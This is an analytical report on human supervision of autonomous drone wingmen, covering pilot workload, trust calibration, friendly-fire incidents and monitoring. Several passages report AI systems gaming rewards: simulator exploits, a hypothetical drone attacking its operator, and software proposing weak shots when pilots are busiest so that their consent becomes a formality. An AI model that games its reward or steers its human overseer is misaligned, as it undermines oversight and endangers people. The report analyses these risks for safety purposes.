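*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The shortfall grew as operators' estimates moved further from what the robots could do. Pilots who don't know their CCAs well will therefore get less out of them, however good the aircraft are. This is a drawback of the Air Force's plan to keep some CCAs in crates until wartime.

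### Three wingmen or eight?

Trevithick cites ratios ranging from three to eight CCAs per fighter. The figure of eight came from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35.

These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing what the pilot has to approve. A pilot might manage eight CCAs after approving attacks on anything hostile in an area for 20 minutes, because each aircraft can go without attention for much of that time. Eight is probably far too many if the pilot has to approve every shot. If an air force promises both a high ratio and a human decision on each shot, its pilots will have very little time for each decision.

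Experiments on how many drones people can follow give some support to the lower ratios, but the evidence is limited. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots gave tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. Occasionally they had to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras timed how long their eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 seconds with three. With four or more, it stayed between those figures.

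None of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots weren't flying the helicopter at the time. Pilots who had lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, especially one they had just dealt with. In combat, the same mistake could lead a pilot to approve a shot by the wrong CCA.

Hartzler and colleagues found that people directing drones in a search-and-rescue experiment performed significantly worse when their workload was heavier. Two recent simulator studies with fighter pilots used four CCAs per pilot, but neither varied the number, so they can't show how many CCAs a pilot can supervise before performance starts to break down.

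Wargames are weaker evidence on this point because the players have time to think and no aircraft to fly. In a 2023 wargame run by the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, teams of experts planned how to use CCAs against China and often sent the drones ahead of the crewed aircraft. That result helps an air force decide what to buy.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest an easy way to get a better answer. Researchers give operators more machines than they can handle and count how many are doing useful work at any moment. The Air Force could try this in simulators by giving F-22 pilots ten CCAs and an enemy to fight.

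Lt. Gen. Cropsey fears that connecting all these aircraft will overwhelm people with data. On December 1, 2026, he told a conference on military simulation and training that cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" pilots and other operators in real time, and that fighting at scale would require "a relatively simple set of decisions".

Cropsey compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but responds to a touch. A phone is simple because its designers decided in advance what the user doesn't need to see, and most wrong taps are easy to undo. If designers simplify a target proposal in the same way, they could leave out the fact that a second sensor disagreed. Cropsey also wants faster and "more lethal" decisions, although he said he tells his own team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt".

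Manufacturers hope that better displays will help. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) reports that BAE Systems unveiled a helmet display in July 2026 intended to turn fighter pilots into one-person command centres. A helmet could spare pilots from looking down at a tablet while they fly, but it would do less to reduce the time they need to think, which Olsen and Goodrich believe makes up most of the effort of working with a robot.

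### Trusting a wingman the right amount

A pilot can save attention most easily by no longer checking the machine's work. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the machine does the task.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from trust, and it is appropriate when trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust should also be specific to the task. A pilot might reasonably trust a CCA to hold formation in cloud, trust it less to recognise an enemy fighter, and hardly trust it at all to tell a military transport from an airliner.

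According to Lee and See, people base their trust on how a machine has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. CCA pilots will have plenty of evidence about how the aircraft flies, because they can watch it, but much less about how well it identifies enemies it has never encountered.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways people get reliance on automation wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when you shouldn't, as the F-22 pilot did with the airliner. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that works. Disuse can be dangerous even when it looks like caution, because a pilot who keeps checking four CCAs that are working properly has less time to notice a missile coming from behind.

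To measure a pilot's calibration, testers need to record how often the pilot approves right proposals separately from how often the pilot approves wrong ones, because the overall approval rate can mislead. Suppose a CCA makes 100 target proposals and 80 are right. A pilot who approves 80 of them looks perfectly calibrated, even if the pilot chose them at random. A random choice would, on average, approve 64 right proposals and 16 wrong ones, and refuse 16 right and four wrong. That makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 for a pilot who approved everything.

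Researchers also use less direct measures. Response times can show whether a pilot stopped to check, and eye trackers show what the pilot looked at. Sensors can detect changes in heart rate, and questionnaires can measure how much people say they trust the machine. But a quick response may come from skill or carelessness, and a raised heart rate is better evidence of stress than of distrust.

A more basic problem with questionnaires is that people don't always act on the trust they report. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a computerized set of flying tasks. The aviators could hand four of the tasks to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but those who felt busier were more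 likely to switch it on when a prompt suggested it.

Accepting help when busy is often wise. In this experiment, participants who used more automation scored better, although their workload didn't feel any lighter. The experiment involved no weapons, but if pilots behave the same way in a cockpit, they will be most willing to accept a CCA's suggestions when they are least able to check them.

### Trust measured in real aircraft

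Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed AI that could dogfight and tried to measure whether pilots trusted it. *Automating Flight Control* describes University of Iowa flights in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. The AI generated flight commands and a safety pilot carried them out, while cockpit sensors recorded the test pilot's physical responses. To model pilots' trust, the contractor SoarTech combined such data with records of how they used the system, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

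In related live flights, nine evaluation pilots worked on a separate mission task while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Across nine scenarios, the researchers could track likely signs of trust in real time, such as how often pilots disengaged the autonomy and how often they looked up to check on it. They left calibration, meaning whether each pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right, for later work.

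Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, went on to test a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live air combat manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to fly the aircraft. With the system, they performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The rise in trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the agent too little before. The better performance is more encouraging, because the researchers measured it in a real jet, under the physical forces of flight.

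ACE pilots sat in the aircraft they monitored, so they could feel a bad turn as it began. A pilot supervising a CCA 40 miles away has only a symbol on a screen and whatever else the datalink sends.

The Air Force has much longer experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which it added to the F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Fighter pilots don't like giving up the controls, so researchers followed the system's introduction closely.

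*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) reports that test pilots' trust came from training, from manoeuvres that resembled a pilot's own, and from how rarely the system stepped in when it wasn't needed. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots over the first year, asking among other things about stories they had heard from one another. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, found that those who thought the system useful were much more likely to use it.

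This is some of the best evidence available because it comes from real pilots using a real system. But Auto-GCAS is easier to trust than a CCA. It does only one thing, no pilot wants to hit the ground, and after a recovery the pilot can usually tell whether it was necessary. Pilots who approve a CCA's target label in training often won't be able to find out whether the label was right unless instructors arrange a way to check.

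### Trust in advice about targets

Two experiments come closer to what a CCA pilot would do. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes one by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each watched four CCAs from a cockpit simulator, reported odd behaviour and picked one aircraft to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one CCA was faulty.

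The faulty aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. In earlier laboratory studies, one faulty machine tended to reduce people's trust in the others, so these experienced pilots seem to have shown good judgement. Their continued trust is justified if the aircraft has a broken sensor, but if the fault is in mission software that all four aircraft share, the other three have it as well and the pilot ought to trust them less.

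Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions in an F-16 simulator to destroy enemy air defences, commanding four CCAs from a tablet. Each mission had five radar tracks, some real and some decoys, and the tablet gave a confidence score for each. A score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. The scores were all accurate in one mission and all misleading in another. In the other two, they changed after three tracks, either from accurate to misleading or the reverse.

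Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. They averaged 3.82 in the missions where the recommendations were accurate throughout or started well, and 2.37 in the other two. They also followed bad recommendations less often. Both results suggest that their trust was fairly well calibrated, but they learned after each decision whether the track had been real, while a pilot in war might learn that a day later or never.

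Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulator company CAE, also concluded that first impressions anchor trust, because trust ratings for a mission that started well and went bad were close to those for a mission that went well throughout. That may be true, but three of the five scores in the mission that went bad were accurate, so its average trust rating would have been fairly high anyway. Comparing ratings from before and after the change would be a better test.

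The French study is the most worrying recent one. Hurault and colleagues put 40 military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, in a virtual-reality cockpit. The aircrew flew low over terrain for 15 minutes, and every 90 seconds a drone's proposal appeared with an image and a statement of the target's position relative to a reference point. They had up to ten seconds to decide whether the statement was correct, which it was in half of the cases.

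At first the aircrew got about half of their answers wrong, no better than chance, and took between seven and eight seconds per answer. Eighteen of them then practised on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes. The next day they got 25 percent wrong, compared with 43 percent for those who hadn't practised, and were about a second faster. The task was a puzzle about directions, so the numbers don't carry over to identifying aircraft. Still, flying low was enough to make trained aircrew's checks of a simple display worthless until they had practised. Both groups later reported similar drops in workload, so those reports would not have shown which group performed better.

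*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The respondents, who were not pilots, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with hidden features belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so 23 percent of the time.

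Respondents with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch when the advice came from an AI. Their chance of switching was 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for those least familiar with AI and 22 percent for those most familiar. If pilots are similar, a short course on how the software works could make them rely on it more than they would with no course.

The respondents barely reacted to information about the AI's quality. Some read that the algorithm had been through extensive testing and training, while others read that it was still being tested. The first group was only about two percentage points more likely to switch. People whose trust was well calibrated would presumably have responded much more to the difference.

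Pilots may well behave differently from the public on this task, although Horowitz and Kahn argue that professionals have no reason to. Pilots spend years learning to identify aircraft, and the respondents who did best in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. Switching also isn't always a bias, since the advice was sometimes correct. But the experiment may understate the danger in one respect, because respondents gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a CCA pilot will usually see the software's label first and may never form an independent view.

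### What design can do, and where it backfires

An interface can show how confident the software is. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw these changes stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working. A CCA could show its pilot a similar score for each track.

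The confidence score has to be accurate, however. Participants in the CAE experiment made more mistakes when they were given a misleading one. They could check the overall score against the readings from each CCA's sensors, which is a sensible feature, but a pilot in a dogfight will rarely have time to use it. The score is least likely to be accurate when the software encounters something its developers didn't prepare it for, such as a new type of decoy.

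The interface can also explain a proposal. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in 2016 with people directing several uncrewed vehicles from a computer. A software agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its top choice was wrong three times out of eight. When the screen also showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, participants chose better between the plans and took no longer to decide. Shillig and colleagues cite a related 2020 study as evidence that transparency improves performance and situational awareness. These operators sat at a desk with time to read, so the results may not hold for a pilot pulling several g.

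Explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations to AI advice on tasks such as law-school admission questions made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A CCA that lists three reasons for labelling a track "hostile" might have the same effect on a hurried pilot. A short note of the strongest evidence against that label, such as "on a civil air route", would probably be more useful.

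Designers can also free up the pilot's attention by automating tasks unrelated to weapons. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* reports a simulator study in which non-pilots worked with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. When the automated pilot steered around enemy ships without waiting for the human to intervene, the aircraft took less damage, but missions took longer. For a CCA, this kind of automation lengthens neglect time and leaves the choice of target to the human.

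Pilots also need to spend time with the aircraft. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in 2022 that CCAs' effectiveness would depend mainly on how well they team with humans, rather than on their weapons and sensors, and she wanted operators involved early in development (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). In September 2026 the Air Force was preparing to use CCAs in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

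Flying together could make calibration worse if the CCA always performs well. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people monitoring automation while doing other tasks caught 82 percent of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. A squadron that trains for a year beside aircraft that never mislabel anything will learn to stop checking the labels. Instructors could prevent this by planting wrong labels in simulator sessions and telling pilots afterwards which ones they missed. The Air Force already plans to do most CCA training in simulators, so this would cost little.

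### When release consent becomes a formality

Consent works as a check only if pilots refuse wrong proposals more often than right ones. A pilot who already knows the situation well can do this with a quick tap, but taking longer doesn't guarantee it. The French aircrew studied each proposal for more than seven seconds and did no better than chance.

Better software makes the problem harder. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposals are right, and the pilot misjudges a quarter of both the right and the wrong ones, about the same as the French aircrew after training. The table shows the average outcome.

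| What the pilot does | Shots at wrong targets | Good shots refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5 | 0 |
| Checks each proposal | About 1 | About 24 |

The pilot's checks prevent nearly four bad shots but also block 24 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad shot does more than about six times as much harm as losing a good one. Checking is clearly right if the wrong targets are likely to be airliners, but if they are likely to be decoys, it mostly wastes opportunities, and refusing a shot at an enemy fighter can get someone killed.

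Pilots will notice that the software is right more often than they are. Most will then stop checking it, which will be reasonable on most days, but the habit will carry over to a day when airliners are nearby. Commanders could tell pilots when to be stricter, but stricter checking only helps if pilots have evidence that the software didn't produce, such as their own radar picture or a controller's knowledge of civilian flights. If the target label and all the evidence for it come from the same CCA, even a careful pilot can only check whether they are consistent with each other.

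The Air Force could measure how well pilots' consent prevents bad shots by inserting false proposals to fire into simulated fights with four or more CCAs and recording how often pilots refuse them. If pilots approved 97 percent of the sound proposals and 95 percent of the false ones, a human would still be deciding on every weapon release, as the service has promised, but pilots would be stopping only one bad shot in 20.

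## How can an autonomous wingman go wrong?

If pilots catch few of the bad shots that a CCA proposes, the number of wrong targets hit depends mostly on how often the aircraft proposes them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of function or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, poor communications, human error, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration and unanticipated situations. A weapon fooled by an enemy decoy can therefore count as having failed even if it is undamaged.

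Engineers often use a narrower definition, in which software fails only when the code doesn't meet its requirements. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, points out that investigators rely on this definition when they clear the software and blame the crew. The broad definition suits CCAs better, because a weapon can hit the wrong aircraft even when every part works as built.

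### Mistaking a friend for an enemy

On the night of March 22, 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had made those criteria broad enough to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry summarized in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

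The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded query and got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

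They had about one minute to decide and were trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board found eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. The British account is more useful to CCA designers because they can't prevent every transponder failure, but they can choose whether an aircraft in a steep descent with no transponder signal counts as a missile.

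The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found three shortfalls in Patriot's performance in the war. The encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, in a way its designers had intended for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, it faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

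Patriot had eight successes and one probable success against those nine. But in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, counts 11 missile engagements in all, two of which hit friendly aircraft. If friends greatly outnumber enemies, a system can therefore stop nearly every real threat and still aim almost a fifth of its engagements at its own side.

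The US Navy made a similar mistake two decades later. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen and launched a missile at each. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile missed, passing one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

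Several of the ship's sources of information had failed or were working badly. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the equipment that should have recognised the jets as friendly wasn't working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The datalink had dropped out repeatedly, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so the two returning jets appeared as "unknown".

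The first jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, leaving them seconds to eject. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the battle watch went almost five minutes without ordering anyone to hold fire. The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, but also that he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it.

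TWZ reported that the Navy later found the same software problem with friend-or-foe identification on other kinds of ship. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the Aegis combat system.

In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the shooters treated the lack of a friendly signal as a reason to suspect an enemy, but broken equipment had caused it. A CCA that uses the same kind of coded query will share this weakness with today's crewed fighters.

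Having a pilot aboard doesn't prevent these mistakes. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 responding to Iranian drones may have shot down all three, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, although US officials hadn't confirmed it. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The pilot ejected and survived, and the investigation is still open (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

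A CCA might well misidentify aircraft less often than people do, but a bad entry in a threat library would affect every CCA that carries it.

### Conditions the developers didn't expect

A classifier learns from examples and usually assigns each new object to one of the classes in those examples. It may do so with a high confidence score even when the object is unlike any of the examples.

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles on the ground. Developers had given it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but still reported about 90 percent confidence.

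Developers of CCA software will probably have the least data on enemy aircraft, which the software most needs to recognize. The United States can fly an F-16 past its own sensors as often as it likes, but it has to estimate much of what a CCA would detect from a Chinese stealth fighter using intelligence and simulation. Air forces also keep some radar modes secret until a war starts so that the enemy can't record them in advance. Even a familiar aircraft may produce a different radar return when it carries new fuel tanks or when the CCA is below it.

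Software written by hand can fail in unfamiliar conditions too. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* traces this to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted anyone would leave the computer running for so long. Congress's auditors later found that after 100 hours the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar was looking for it in the wrong place.

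The Air Force plans to fly its CCAs rarely in peacetime, so squadrons will have fewer chances to find such errors. For example, a fault that never appeared in a two-hour test flight could emerge if units kept the aircraft powered up on alert for days at a time.

### Two confirmations of the same mistake

Eleven days after the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. Published accounts differ on how this happened.

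According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards the battery. Each report made the others seem more credible. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

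Hawley describes an unintended launch that began with a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, units had started keeping their launchers on standby. Their computers could remain in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries wanted them to prepare and said, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

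Hawley's version explains why a cautious order led to a shot. It may also fit the official summary, since the officer's words had the same effect as an order to launch. In either version, the people involved saw what looked like an incoming missile and had very little time. An Army general later described the work of a Patriot crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

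A group of CCAs could reproduce both problems. Suppose each of two aircraft mislabels 5 percent of friendly jets as hostile. If their mistakes were independent, both would mislabel about 1 in 400 friendly jets. But if the second CCA copies its label from the first, or runs the same software on similar data, both could mislabel as many as 1 in 20. The pilot would see two confirmations either way, so a display should show whether they came from separate evidence.

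Something similar to the standby order could happen with a CCA. A pilot might approve attacks on anything hostile in an area, put the CCA on hold when friendly aircraft pass through, and release the hold ten minutes later so that it can rejoin the formation. If releasing the hold also revives the old approval, the CCA may fire at something the pilot has never looked at, even though the software followed its instructions exactly. Designers could prevent this by making every hold cancel earlier approvals, though the pilot would then have to give them again.

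Several aircraft can also interfere with one another even when each behaves sensibly. Four CCAs that each attack the nearest enemy may all fire at the same jet and leave its wingman free to shoot back. One CCA may manoeuvre into another's line of fire. These problems can't appear in tests with a single CCA, and may be harder to predict if the aircraft run mission software from different companies.

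### Losing control of the aircraft

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The Air Force paused YFQ-42A flight tests until May 21, when they resumed with corrected software.

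An autopilot needs accurate figures for an aircraft's weight and balance point, because both affect how strongly the nose responds when the control surfaces move. If the aircraft is more tail-heavy than the software is set up for, a normal command can pitch the nose up too far. Just after takeoff, the aircraft has little height in which to recover, and anyone on the ground has almost no time to help.

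This was a failure of flight autonomy, so we can't infer from it how well a CCA would choose targets. But a basic error in the software's model of its own aircraft got past whatever checks came before the flight. That calculation is harder on a combat mission, because the balance shifts as the aircraft burns fuel and releases missiles that weigh about 350 pounds each.

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter, perhaps a Su-57, appears to have shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. People nearby filmed two jets flying close together before one fired a missile at the other. The wreckage, which fell in Ukrainian-held territory, showed that the downed jet was an S-70. Most outside observers think the operators lost control of the drone and the fighter pilot destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

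Russia hasn't published an explanation. A broken link, jamming or a fault in the drone could have caused the loss of control. Nobody outside Russia knows how long the pilot followed the S-70 before firing. A mistaken attack is also possible, though less likely because the two aircraft were flying close together. If the pilot wanted to protect the S-70's secrets, the attempt only partly worked, because the Ukrainians recovered the wreckage.

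### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Some mission software learns by reinforcement. A program plays through a huge number of simulated fights, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the highest score. The result, called a policy, may score very well while doing something its designers never wanted.

The best-known air combat example comes from DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, when a program by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program often flew straight at him and fired its gun as the two jets closed. American pilots aren't allowed to practise head-on gun attacks because the jets could collide.

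The simulator made these attacks attractive. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope and colleagues, 2021), by the Lockheed Martin team that came second, describes the contest. A jet damaged any opponent inside a narrow cone between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its nose, without firing simulated bullets. Two jets flying towards each other at ten miles a minute each cross that zone in about 1.4 seconds and meet less than 0.3 seconds later. A human can barely aim in that time, but Heron's program could, helped by exact information about the other jet's position that no real sensor would provide.

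Whether this was a failure is debatable. The contest allowed such attacks, and a pilot losing a real dogfight might want a wingman that could make them. But a simulated jet costs nothing to replace, and a commander who wanted the aircraft back would probably have ordered different tactics. Pope and colleagues trained several policies with different rewards, and one learned to take aggressive shots from the side and head-on, while another was more cautious. Small choices in designing the rewards can therefore determine how much risk an aircraft takes.

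In 2021 DARPA made its simulations more realistic by adding missiles and a second friendly aircraft, partly to see whether the programs would hold fire when a friendly aircraft was in the way. Software of this kind first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and DARPA's program manager acknowledged some differences between the flight results and the simulations.

By September 2023, the X-62A was dogfighting a crewed F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The software now had to follow the safety rules that pilots follow in training. DARPA reported that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

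The 2020 head-on attacks are therefore poor evidence of how today's software flies, but they are relevant to its origins because Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, bought Heron in 2021.

Learning programs can also exploit errors in the simulator. In 1998, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. The programs were supposed to brake gently, but as Lehman and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), some applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero. They got perfect scores for braking that would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

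Researchers have published few comparable cases from recent air combat software, and companies have little reason to publicize mistakes they fixed during training. Subtle failures would also be hard to notice. For example, a policy that loses many points whenever it is shot down might learn to hang back and leave the F-22 exposed, which would look like sensible caution in most fights.

### The drone that killed its operator

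A more dramatic story of this kind spread around the world in June 2023. Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders. Many news outlets reported this as an actual simulation.

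The simulation never happened. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

He was right about the incentive, but the story leaves out several steps. The simulator would have to let the drone attack the operator, and the program would have to try this during training and gain points for it. Developers normally stop training a policy before they put it on an aircraft, so a CCA would repeat behavior that had scored well in training rather than invent a new way to gain points in the middle of a mission.

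A milder version is easier to believe. If developers rewarded software for every shot that a simulated pilot approved, it might learn to propose its weakest shots when the pilot was busiest, since busy people are more likely to approve them. The operator would remain alive and in command, and the record would show that a human approved each launch.

### Enemies who study the software

Enemies can cause these failures deliberately. The United States uses a small air-launched decoy, the MALD, that imitates the radar returns of larger aircraft, and its enemies can build similar ones. A CCA that carries two missiles could use both on cheap decoys. An enemy could also fly its own aircraft along an airliner's route, hoping the software will either ignore them or later shoot at a real airliner.

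Software that plays extremely well can still lose to an opponent that has studied it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into an unusual position that KataGo misjudged. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Air combat is much messier than Go, and an enemy can't play millions of practice games against a CCA unless it captures or copies the software. But a downed aircraft can give the enemy a chance to do that, as the S-70 did for Ukraine.

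An intruder in the system could change a threat library, forge an order or corrupt an update before the Air Force distributed it to the whole fleet, all without having to fool the aircraft's sensors. An attack that crashed the software would alert its users, but a changed threat-library entry for one type of aircraft might have no visible effect until a CCA met that type.

### What would the pilot notice?

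| What has gone wrong | What the pilot is likely to see before launch |
|---|---|
| Faulty autopilot | An aircraft that pitches, rolls or loses height for no reason |
| Loss of control | An aircraft that ignores orders or leaves its route |
| Jamming | Missing or late data |
| Misidentified aircraft | An ordinary "hostile" symbol |
| Conditions unlike the training data | An ordinary symbol, perhaps with a high confidence score |
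| Several CCAs repeating one mistake | Stronger agreement than usual |
| Convincing decoy, or a hidden change to the software | An ordinary symbol |
| Misread order | An aircraft that seems to be obeying |
| Policy that exploits its reward | Odd flying, or nothing unusual if the flaw affects only which shots it proposes |

The problems in the top three rows can destroy an expensive jet and kill people on the ground if it crashes. But they affect how the aircraft moves or communicates, so a pilot or controller has some chance of noticing them. Most of the other problems affect how the software assesses other aircraft, and the CCA may fly normally while it attacks the wrong one.

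Someone with different information might still see the mistake. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had understood the wider situation in the air. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Super Hornet crews had the best information. They could see the missiles coming and had a military radio. An airliner's crew probably wouldn't see the missile, and they have no direct way to contact the pilot who approved the shot.

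## Could misbehaviour be detected and stopped in time?

The Super Hornet crews near the Gettysburg could see that the ship was making a mistake, but its missiles were already in the air. A monitor inside a CCA could intervene sooner, though the misbehaviour it can detect depends on the information available to it.

| Misbehaviour | Example | What a monitor needs | Is a simple rule enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
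| Breaking a flight limit | Flying into a hillside | The aircraft's position and speed, and a map of the terrain | Yes |
| Breaking an order | Firing outside the permitted area or after the time limit | The order, a clock, the aircraft's position and the state of its weapons | Usually |
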